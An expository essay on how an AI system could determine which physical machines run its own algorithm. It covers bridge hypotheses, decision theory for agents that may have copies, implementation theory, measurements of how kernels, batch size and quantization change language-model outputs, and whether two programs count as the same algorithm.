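# Choosing the Level of Description for an AI System's Own Algorithm

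## How an AI system looks for its own algorithm in a physical world

An AI system that reasons about the physical world is also part of that world, since its computation runs on particular chips in a particular building. It may therefore have to work out which of the physical processes around it are running its own algorithm. The answer depends on the *level of description* used to specify the algorithm, which can range from a table of inputs and outputs down to the logic gates on a chip. Each level fixes some details of the computation and leaves others open, and this determines which physical processes fit the description. The problem belongs to agent foundations (the theory of idealised reasoning agents) and to decision theory, and it draws on an older philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical object to compute anything.

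Suppose a developer ships a language model as a set of files containing its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the program that applies them. The model's picture of the world contains two machines. One runs the files as shipped, and the other runs a quantized version, a copy in which an engineer has rounded the weights to a coarser format to save memory. The two machines answer most questions alike and a few differently. The second machine counts as the same system if the system is defined as whatever runs this network, give or take some rounding, but not if it is defined as whatever runs these exact numbers, even though the physical facts are the same in both cases.

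### Why an agent inside the world has to ask

Working out which processes in a model of the world are, or might be, oneself is *self-location*. The classical theory of ideal prediction had no need of it, because it put the predictor outside the world. In Ray Solomonoff's problem of 1964, an agent receives a stream of bits from an environment and predicts the next one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, writes the problem as a score. The environment may be any Turing machine M, an abstract computer that here stands for a set of laws, and a predictor A earns

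SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A)

where S_M(A) measures how well A predicts the output of M, and ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits it takes to specify M. Simple environments thus count for more. Nothing in the sum represents the hardware that A runs on, and M can affect A only by sending it bits.

Soares then looks for the matching score for an agent computed by the universe it inhabits. Almost all Turing machines contain nothing that resembles A, so it would be strange to test A against all of them. The right set may be the machines that "embed" A, but Soares offers no definition of embedding and reports that intuitions about it "have been difficult to formalize". The level of description matters here because the size of the set depends on whether A is a function, a program or a pattern of voltages.

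Restricting the old theory to simpler environments does not make it work for a predictor inside the world. Soares describes a predictor that considers only environments with short specifications that run for at most t steps per turn. To simulate them all, the predictor must run for more than t steps per turn, and so must any universe that contains it. It therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the general difficulty among the field's main obstacles. An agent inside the world needs models small enough to fit there, and it has to treat itself as another physical system made of parts.

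Prediction aside, the hardware can determine what an agent is able to do. In a game that Soares describes, a box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can take all ten by cracking the box, but this requires reversing a hash, which takes a lot of computation. If the agent gives off too much heat, a thermometer triggers a mechanism that destroys every prize. Whether a clever agent could crack the box and stay cool depends on the machine it runs on. Suppose the quantized copy draws less power than the shipped version. Then the two machines have different options in this game, even if they would answer every question about it identically, and a table of their inputs and outputs would not show the difference.

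### Physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses

The general problem is called naturalized induction. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines the task as building a reasoning method that treats the reasoner, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. A *physical hypothesis* is an account of what the physical world contains and how it changes. A *bridge hypothesis* links the agent's inputs, outputs or computation to particular things in a physical hypothesis. In the opening case, the two machines, their memory contents and their wiring all belong to the physical hypothesis, while "My weights are the numbers in the left-hand machine" is a bridge hypothesis. An agent could have a complete and correct physical hypothesis and still lack a bridge hypothesis.

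The gap between an agent's observations and its world model exists because they come in different formats. Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction*, an essay on what the problem means for decision theory, describes the observations as things like numbers and strings, and the world model as consisting of things like atoms. Something has to connect the two, and that connection can be wrong.

Suppose a robot's camera feed contains a red flash every evening. A lamp across the street may flash at dusk and the camera may record it accurately, or nothing outside may flash and the sensor may misfire when the air cools. The first hypothesis puts the complication in the world, while the second puts it in the link between the world and the data. Both fit everything the robot has seen so far. If someone moves the camera into a warm room with a view of the same street, the first hypothesis predicts that the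 flash will still appear, and the second predicts that it won't.

An agent needs some penalty for complicated links between the physical world and its own data. Without one, it can find its whole stream of experience in a pebble, given a long enough dictionary from atoms to sensations. If the penalty is too large, it will favour a world whose basic objects look just like its data. Bensinger counts the choice of sensible prior probabilities for these links, which he calls bridge hypotheses, among the open subproblems. His follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, describes them as "extremely awkward". One of his worries is that a scheme that works on one kind of brain might fail after a move to new hardware. Such moves are common for software, which people routinely copy, round and recompile.

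### How a choice can depend on who counts as oneself

Where the agent draws the line matters mainly because it often changes the agent's decisions. How it changes them depends on the agent's decision theory.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, where the agent weights each of its world models by that model's probability given past observations and the action itself. If another machine's output tends to match its own, the agent treats its action as evidence about that output, even when no signal passes between the two machines.

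An agent using causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. It imagines intervening on its action and holds fixed everything the action does not influence. This includes a distant machine's choice, unless the agent thinks it might itself be that machine.

Under logical decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output on every machine that runs the algorithm. Its choice can therefore depend on which machines those are.

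A pair of cases from Oesterheld, applied here to the two machines, shows how the decision can depend on which machines the system counts as itself. Each machine is in a room with a button, and both have the same goals. Pressing the shipped machine's button creates 1 unit of value, and pressing the quantized machine's button destroys 50. The system knows that the shipped machine is an instance of itself. A causal agent that does not count the quantized machine as itself concludes that it is in the shipped machine's room and presses, for a gain of 1. If it counts both machines and thinks each room equally likely, it refrains, because pressing has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5. It would break even at a 1 in 51 chance of being in the quantized machine's room. An evidential agent refrains either way, provided the two machines' outputs are correlated closely enough, because pressing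 would indicate that both machines press, for a total of −49.

The evidential agent's choice also depends on its judgement about rounding when the machines are in two different possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the quantized machine could be the agent, the agent's observations don't rule out the bad world, and with even odds the sum is again −24.5. If the quantized machine could not be the agent, nobody in the bad world makes the agent's observations, so the agent concludes that world isn't real and presses.

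Oesterheld thinks logical decision theories avoid the difficulty, and he sketches an evidential version in which the agent doesn't have to search for itself. The agent pretends to be a non-physical object added to every world model, and it reasons from the correlations between that object's output and events in the world. The drawback is that, in the two-world case, the agent refuses to press the button even if the bad world quite obviously contains no copy of it. Some formulations also still require choosing a description. A comment under Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* explains updateless decision theory, a closely related theory, as one in which the "action" is that "this source code implements this policy", and source code is one of several levels of description.

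### What it takes for a machine to run an algorithm

"Wherever that algorithm runs" presupposes that some machines run a given algorithm and others do not. Philosophers call the relation between a machine and the algorithm it runs *implementation*. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), early accounts of implementation required only some mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a computational model, under which the system's transitions match the model's. Such mappings are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises through four values. If we label those values 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has gone through the states of a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input.

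A stricter definition also covers steps that did not happen. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) starts from a machine with states S, inputs I and outputs O, and a rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) for every pair of state and input. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping f from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones such that, for every rule, if the system is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ and produce an output o′ with f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′. "For every rule" includes rules that never came into play, and "reliably" excludes matches that depend on lucky circumstances. The rock fails because the same temperature would lead to a lower one in the evening.

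A lamp with a push-button illustrates the point about recordings. The lamp is either on or off. Pressing the button flips its state and not pressing leaves it unchanged, which gives four rules, one for each combination of state and input. Someone films the lamp for four steps, starting from off, and later plays the film on a screen beside a button that isn't connected to anything. The table compares the lamp and the film on the original inputs and on inputs that differ only at step 2.

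| Step | Original input | Lamp | Film | Altered input | Lamp | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | press | on | on | press | on | on |
| 2 | no press | on | on | press | off | on |
| 3 | press | off | off | press | on | off |
| 4 | press | on | on | press | off | on |

The film matches the lamp perfectly on the original inputs. With one extra button press, the lamp's states differ from step 2 on, but the film stays the same. It has a picture for each state that came up and no mechanism that would take it from one state to another in response to the button. The film mirrors what Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, calls a *trace*, the series of states on one particular run. He makes the same point about a videotape of his own life. Similarly, a log that replays a language model's answers from last Tuesday would give Tuesday's answer to a new question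 on Wednesday.

A language model's state has many parts. For such systems, Chalmers represents the state as a list of components, with rules that determine each component's next value from the current values. He adds the condition that each component must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. A machine that produced the right answers but had nothing inside it that matched the components would not implement the algorithm.

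### Which description, and how the system could know

Under this definition, the quantized machine does not implement a description that lists the shipped numbers, because it holds different ones. It does implement a description that lists the rounded numbers, and both machines may implement some looser description. Chalmers expects this sort of overlap. He notes that the computer on his desk runs a text editor, a clock program and many smaller computations at once, and that there is "no canonical mapping" from an object to the computation it performs. He maintains that whether a machine implements a *given* computation is still an objective matter, which Oesterheld doubts. But even if Chalmers is right, someone has to specify the computation before anyone can determine whether a machine implements it. This leaves open which description a system should use when it searches the world for itself.

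Knowing which level of description matters does not tell a system which description is true of it. A system could have a firm rule from an engineer that precision counts and still be unable to tell whether its own numbers are the shipped ones or the rounded ones. It could also find a trustworthy record of its precision without knowing whether precision should count. In a comment on his post *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger says that naturalistic reasoning includes everything useful about "the physical conditions for your computations", and a system can be ignorant of much of that. In the button example, suppose a causal agent counts only a machine with the shipped numbers as itself. Before it presses, it still needs odds of better than fifty to one that it is not in the other room, running on the rounded numbers.

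## Which machines fit the source code, the weights, the kernels or the gates

An engineer could describe the model in the opening example by its shipped numbers, its rounded numbers, its program, the compiled routines that run on its chips, or the circuits in those chips. A machine that fits a more detailed description doesn't always fit a less detailed one.

### What each description fixes

The *input-output function* specifies which output follows each input, but not the steps between. Every machine that gives the right outputs fits it, including an impossibly large lookup table. For a language model, the input is a text and the output is a list of scores, one for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Under *greedy decoding* it always picks the token with the highest score, so chance should play no part.

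The source code specifies how to compute the scores. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of matrix multiplication, but it does not specify the entries of most of the matrices. A model with random weights that produces gibberish runs the same source code as the trained model, and so does a copy retrained to refuse every request.

The weights supply the values that the source code leaves out, and together they define a mathematical function if the arithmetic is exact. Chips round, so no machine in use fits this description exactly. Many machines fit it if some rounding error is allowed, but someone has to decide how much to allow.

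The number format determines how many digits a machine keeps at each step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compare three formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the digits. FP16 and BF16 each use 16 bits, with 10 for the digits in FP16 and 7 in BF16. A machine can also store numbers in one format and calculate in another. Their LayerCast scheme stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. A machine running LayerCast and a machine that does everything in BF16 can hold identical weights and still round differently at every layer.

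A *kernel* is the compiled routine that carries out an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. It determines the order in which the chip adds numbers and when it rounds. One operation often has several kernels. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, picks its 8-bit integer kernel from a priority list, according to *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), and the chip limits which ones can run. Copying the same files to a new server can therefore change the kernel without anyone intending it.

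Servers also process several users' requests together, as a batch. The batch size can affect which kernel runs and how it divides up its sums.

A full description of a chip's logic gates, its elementary circuits, can distinguish machines whose outputs are always identical. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that A100 graphics chips at two hosting companies gave bit-for-bit identical results. NVIDIA ships the A100 with 108 of its 128 processing blocks active, and chip makers commonly use such a margin to disable faulty blocks. Two A100s may therefore do the same calculations in different physical blocks.

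| Description | What it leaves open | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | Every step between input and output | Any machine with the same table |
| Source code alone | The weights, and with them most of the behaviour | Every model that uses this program, trained or not |
| Source code and weights, exact arithmetic | Rounding | Strictly none; many within a tolerance |
| The same, with a number format | The order of additions | Machines of many makes that use the format |
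| The same, with the kernels | The batch size and the circuits | Machines that add and round in the same order |
| The same, with the batch size | The circuits | The same machines, when they handle equally many requests at once |
| Logic gates, without memory contents | The program and the weights | Every chip of that design |

The last row shows why a lower-level description doesn't always keep everything in the one above it and add detail. A graphics chip has the same gates whether it runs a language model or a weather simulation, so its circuit diagram doesn't specify any of the model unless the description also lists what is in memory. The same matrix kernel can also be used by thousands of different models. Quantization replaces the shipped model's weights with other numbers, so it changes the function the model computes rather than adding detail.

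### A unit with four inputs

All of this can be checked by hand on a unit with four on/off inputs, a, b, c and d, whose weights are 1.0, 0.04, 0.04 and −1.0. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs "press" if the sum is greater than zero. Without the weights, the source code determines the output for only one of the 16 input combinations, the one with every input off, because its sum is zero whatever the weights are. For each of the other 15, the output depends on the weights.

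With these weights and exact arithmetic, the unit presses on 10 inputs. If d is off, any of the other three is enough, which accounts for 7 of them. If d is on, a must also be on, along with b or c or both, which accounts for the other 3.

Now suppose the chip rounds to two significant digits after every addition. One kernel adds from left to right. With all four inputs on, it computes

1.0 + 0.04 = 1.04 → 1.0

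1.0 + 0.04 = 1.04 → 1.0

1.0 − 1.0 = 0

and does not press. Another kernel adds b and c first:

0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

1.0 + 0.08 = 1.08 → 1.1

1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1

When all inputs are on, the kernel that adds the small weights together first presses, because their sum is large enough to survive the rounding. The left-to-right kernel adds them one at a time and loses each to rounding, so it doesn't press. The two kernels agree on every other combination of inputs. In total, the left-to-right kernel presses on 7 combinations and the other on 8. A kernel that added a and d first would press on the same 10 combinations as exact arithmetic, because the two large weights would cancel before it added the small ones. The function therefore depends on the order of addition as well as the weights and the number format.

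An engineer who quantizes the unit by rounding its weights to one decimal gets 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 and −1.0. This version presses on the 4 inputs with a on and d off, whatever the values of b and c. The order of addition no longer matters because every sum is exact.

| Inputs | How many | Exact | Left to right | b and c first | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a on, d off | 4 | press | press | press | press |
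| a and d off, b or c on | 3 | press | press | press | no |
| a and d on, exactly one of b and c on | 2 | press | no | no | no |
| all on | 1 | press | no | press | no |
| all others | 6 | no | no | no | no |

The *agreement rate* of two systems is the probability that they give the same output in the situation considered. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the two rounding kernels have an agreement rate of 15/16, or about 94%. The exact unit and the quantized one agree on 10 of 16. The two kernels disagree only when every input is on, but if that is the situation that matters, their agreement rate is zero despite the high average.

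The gates add another kind of variety. The left-to-right kernel's table is the same as "not d, and (a or b or c)". One circuit for it feeds a, b and c into an OR gate and combines the result with "not d" in an AND gate. Another combines each of a, b and c separately with "not d" and joins the three results in an OR gate. The two circuits give the same output for all 16 inputs, but only the first has a wire that carries "a or b or c". Neither contains the number 0.04 or adds anything. By Chalmers's condition that each component of a computation needs its own region of the physical system, neither circuit implements the unit that adds up weights, although both fit its table. (Whether such versions should still count as one algorithm is a separate question.)

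### Changing only the kernel, the batch size or the chip

Real formats have more digits than the toy chip, but they lose small numbers in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. A computer returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, it returns 0.1. In another example, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

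Thinking Machines attributes the variation in language models' outputs under greedy decoding, on most servers, to changes in load. When a batch is small, a kernel may split each sum among several processors to keep them busy, which changes the order of additions and so can change the result. A popular alternative explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of additions unpredictable too. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines disputes this for most servers, since a graphics chip that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times gets the same bits every time.

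To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth; 992 then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the default kernels took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, and the best batch-independent version took 42 seconds.

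The weights and kernels compute a fixed function of all the requests the server receives, but not of any single request, because the answer one user gets also depends on how busy the server is. A description of the algorithm therefore has to specify whether its input is one conversation or the whole batch, as well as how much detail to include.

Yuan and colleagues measured the extent of such differences by running four models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is small and writes out long chains of reasoning. Its answers diverged between configurations on over 90% of the mathematics problems in MATH500 when run in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32, kept the figure below 3.4%. Most of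 the divergence therefore came from rounding during the calculation, not from the precision of the stored weights.

Some of these differences reached the final answers. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,200 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer moves the score by 3.3 points, and the standard deviation amounts to roughly three problems. Tiny errors can have this effect because two candidate tokens are sometimes nearly tied. In one example, "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) and slightly less probable in another (46.64% to 46.65%). Once two texts differ by a word, each later token depends on a different text.

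Yuan and colleagues varied whole configurations, so their results don't isolate the effect of the kernel. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) kept the weights, prompts, chip and serving program the same and swapped one 8-bit integer matrix kernel for another. In the runs that Chen repeated after a restart, each kernel reproduced its own text exactly, but the two kernels produced different text for all 64 continuations of 256 tokens. Chen calls them "two different deterministic functions". Given the same preceding text at every step, the kernels produced different tokens at 4.7% of 16,384 positions. The rate was 34% among the tenth of positions where the top two tokens were closest in score, and it fell to zero where the gap was wide.

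Chen also traced where the kernels diverge. Whole numbers, unlike rounded fractions, add up to the same total in any order, so the difference had to arise afterwards, when each kernel multiplies the total by scale factors and rounds the result. Within single layers, the difference affected about five in every million numbers, never by more than the smallest step BF16 can represent. Chen then changed the weights' scale factors to powers of two, by which a computer can normally multiply without losing digits. After that change, the two kernels agreed on every text tested, 8 from a model with 1.7 billion weights and 16 from one with 8 billion.

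But this repair meant rewriting 573,440 numbers in the smaller model's files. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) reaches the same agreement by requantizing the model, which changed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by between −0.28% and +0.48%. Like the four-input unit with rounded weights, the altered models give the same results under both kernels because their numbers differ from those in the original models. An agent that counts only the shipped numbers as its own would have to exclude these altered versions.

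Different kernels can produce the same complete answer. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* reports that three integer kernels in vLLM gave identical output under greedy decoding. That test used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often kernels agree.

Chips differ because part of the order of addition is built into them. The matrix units of an A100, for example, add eight products to a running total in one step, and other generations group their sums differently. Cankaya reports that outputs repeat to the last bit once five things are fixed:

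- the model of chip
- the exact weights in their deployed format
- the way the work is divided among chips
- the software and its kernels
- the batch size at each step

Number format and precision had the largest effect in these experiments, followed by the choice of kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) and the model of chip. Batch size mattered less. This ranking is rough and comes only from NVIDIA hardware.

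The one exception to this repeatability is kernels that let processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines holds that the ordinary forward pass of a language model contains no such kernels, but Cankaya found one in vLLM's code for certain quantized models, and its results changed from run to run. For a machine running that kernel, a description that specifies the weights, kernel, chip and batch size is consistent with more than one output.

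Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the graphics chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it matched four types of NVIDIA chip exactly. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all of the 71 million intermediate numbers compared. This splits the kernel description in two. If the kernel is a particular sequence of additions and roundings, the ordinary processor fits. If it is a piece of code compiled for a graphics chip, the processor does not fit, even though every number it produces is the same. (Someone who knows how each setup rounds can also use outputs to infer the hardware.)

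### When a compiler departs from the source code

Rounding differences mostly affect near-ties, but compiled code can depart much further from its source. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September of that year. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs under "strict equivalence standards". These are meant to give users answers of the same quality on all three, which is a looser requirement than identical outputs.

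One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, a configuration error on TPU servers, occasionally gave high scores to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

Engineers had worked around the compiler fault in December 2024. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler could run some operations in FP32 because this was faster. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then gave different results, and that token was sometimes excluded. In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain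 batch sizes and model configurations. The failure also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

The source code allowed for some error, since it called for an approximate search. But according to Anthropic, the approximation was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens, so losing the most likely one far exceeded the allowed error. A TPU server with an affected batch size held the right weights and ran code compiled from the right source, but it did not reliably make the transitions that the source called for. Under the definition of implementation that requires every rule to hold, the server implemented its compiled routine and not the source code. Anthropic's engineers eventually switched to an exact search and moved more of the calculation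 to FP32. They warn that the corrected version may still differ slightly from the old one in which borderline tokens it considers.

### How often quantized versions change an answer

Quantization usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so developers often treat the quantized model as the same model. To count the individual answers that quantization changes, a researcher has to separate its effect from those of kernels, batches and serving programs. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) did this for Clef-flash and Clef, models with 9 and 27 billion weights that choose one option from a fixed list. They put the same 2,400 questions to each version and counted how often the chosen option changed.

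| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Serving program | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Weights quantized to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Quantization to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than anything else. The result at 8 bits is less clear. The mildest 8-bit version of Clef-flash changed 21 decisions compared with the original, while restarting a 4-bit version of the same model, with the same files on the same machine, changed 20. Blagojevich and Sunderland could not fully explain the restart effect, and the batches in those runs may also have differed. They tested only one device and two models from one family. Still, if an 8-bit copy doesn't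 count as "the same system" because it answers differently, it is hard to justify counting a restarted server that changes nearly as many answers.

*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports similar rates on a much larger set of 307,900 decisions. Its 8-bit versions of three small models kept between 98.92% and 99.19% of the original choices. In a separate check of 1,200 decisions with the largest of the three, changing only the serving software and changing only the precision each preserved 99.17%. The software therefore mattered as much as 8-bit rounding in that check, though it generally mattered less for the Clef models. The paper also tested merging the models' adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added on top of a base model, into the main weights in advance. Merging would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it changed 0.45% to 0.68% of choices.

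Results for text classifiers go in the same direction but rest on few cases. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found no changed labels in 128 comparisons for each of two model families when the model moved from a GPU to a CPU, and 1 change in 192 for each family after 8-bit quantization. Zero changes in 128 is compatible with a true rate of around 2%, so these counts can't establish that the chip matters less than quantization. However, the underlying scores moved much less when only the chip changed.

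Accuracy is a poor test of whether a quantized version computes the same function. On a full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Clef gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but it changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images, where 4-bit quantization barely affected accuracy but changed 265 of 9,000 answers. Counts of changed answers understate how much the function has changed, because the scores behind an answer can shift without changing it.

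The changes cluster where the original model was unsure, as they did in Chen's comparison of kernels. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization mainly reduced confidence on questions where the full model was already doubtful. In the study by Blagojevich and Sunderland, Clef-flash gave its preferred option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the full set of questions. One 4-bit version changed the decision on about one in four of these questions, and these changes made up 86% of its total. Where the original model was at least 90% confident, the same version changed 11 decisions out of 18,125. The overall agreement rate was about 95%, but it was near 76% on the doubtful questions and above 99.9% on the confident ones. In the two-room case, a system that is nearly undecided about pressing the button should use something like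 the lower figure to predict what its quantized copy will do.

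## When two programs count as the same algorithm

A system that has to find itself among many versions of a program might try to avoid choosing between them. It could identify with a whole class of programs, in the way that 1/2, 2/4 and 50/100 are all ways of writing one number. On this proposal an algorithm is a class of equivalent programs, and a machine runs the algorithm if it runs any program in the class. (What it takes for a physical machine to run a program at all is a separate question.)

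The proposal needs an *equivalence relation*, a rule that divides programs into classes that don't overlap. The relation must be *transitive*: if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Otherwise B would share one class with A and another with C, and the classes would overlap.

### Four candidate relations

Merge sort and insertion sort are a useful test because they both put a list in order but do it in different ways. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and compares it with the items already in order, starting from the largest, until it finds the item's place. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first items and taking the smaller.

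On the list 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort makes 6 comparisons and merge sort makes 4. If the list is already in order, insertion sort needs 3, while merge sort still needs 4. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis (1998) proves that merge sort never needs more than n · log₂(n) comparisons for n items, with the logarithm rounded up. For 1,000 items, that limit is 10,000 comparisons, while insertion sort can need 499,500.

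The strictest candidate relation is sameness of text. Under it, a merge sort program is equivalent only to its exact copies, and adding a comment makes it a different algorithm. A slightly looser relation ignores variable names, but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, point out that names can matter. If a programmer replaces a variable's name with the whole text of *War and Peace*, the compiler has to read all of it and may crash.

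A third candidate is sameness of steps. In the strict form that Blass and colleagues discuss, called behavioural equivalence, two programs must have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. Variable names are part of a state, so copies of a program that differ only in those names count as different unless someone adds an exception for them. Equivalence also depends on what counts as one step. For example, one program might work through a tree of 63 yes/no questions, in which each answer determines the next question, and reach a result after 6 of them. Another might look up all 63 answers and then consult a gigantic table. If each does all its work in a single step, the two are behaviourally equivalent, unless the description of their states includes which answers they looked up.

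The loosest standard counts two programs as the same algorithm if they compute the same input-output function, which makes merge sort and insertion sort one algorithm. A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), rejects this standard as too coarse. The standard would also treat a fast method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points as the same algorithm as a search through every possible network.

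| Relation | Merge sort and a copy with renamed variables | Merge sort and a step-by-step translation into another language | Merge sort and insertion sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | different | different | different |
| Same text, ignoring names | same | different | different |
| Same steps, ignoring names | same | same | different |
| Same function | same | same | same |

Even whether two programs compute the same function can depend on what else is running. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) compares a program that sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to it with a program that sets x to 1 and then to 2. Run alone, both leave x at 2. But if another process sets x to 5 between the two steps, the first program leaves x at 6 and the second leaves it at 2.

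### Why no program can always test for the same function

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) notes that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and which is known to be unsolvable. For any program P with a fixed input, we can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Another program, Z, outputs 0 for every n. Q and Z compute the same function if P never stops, but if P stops after 500 steps, they differ from n = 500 onwards. A reliable test for whether Q and Z compute the same function would therefore reveal whether P stops.

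Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program P, whether P will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text. If D stops when H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever when H predicts that it will stop, H is wrong about D either way.

Some particular cases can still be settled. A mathematician can prove that merge sort and insertion sort compute the same function by proving that each sorts every list. When there are finitely many inputs, a program can also check them all, as with the 16 inputs of the small unit described earlier. A language model with a limit on the length of its text also has finitely many inputs, but if it accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 texts of that length, too many to check. The class of programs with the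 same function exists regardless, as Yanofsky observes, but a system may be unable to find out which programs are in it.

### Chains of small changes

The logician Richard Shore had asked for a precise relation that captures when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues argue in response that no equivalence relation on programs, including the four above, matches what people mean by "the same algorithm". They support this claim with examples but do not prove it.

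One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets the remainders 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions here. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, so this version gets 6 in one step, without producing the 12. Most mathematicians would call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", although the steps differ and someone who can subtract but not divide could carry out only Euclid's own version.

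Moving to a lower level of description doesn't settle whether two programs are the same algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions can become the same low-level program. Blass and colleagues object that this match is an accident of how the machine was programmed, since the versions would still differ if it did long division in decimal notation.

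Their most serious objection concerns transitivity, and one of its examples comes from Blass's way of alphabetizing exam papers. He deals the papers into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion, and merges the stacks in pairs until one is left. He uses stacks of about three to five papers for convenience. With one paper per stack, the method is merge sort, and with all the papers in one stack, it is insertion sort. The table shows the method applied to 64 papers.

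| Papers per stack | Stacks | Most comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (merge sort) | 64 | 321 |
| 2 | 32 | 321 |
| 4 | 16 | 337 |
| 8 | 8 | 409 |
| 16 | 4 | 605 |
| 32 | 2 | 1,055 |
| 64 (insertion sort) | 1 | 2,016 |

Changing from stacks of two to stacks of four seems to alter only a detail of the method. The last change, from two stacks of 32 to a single stack of 64, is bigger, but a teacher could make it gradually by moving one paper at a time from the second stack to the first. No single move would add more than 61 comparisons. If every pair of neighbours in this chain counts as the same algorithm, then by transitivity so do merge sort and insertion sort. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either say that two neighbours that hardly differ are different algorithms or give up transitivity, and without transitivity programs don't divide into classes that a system could identify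 with.

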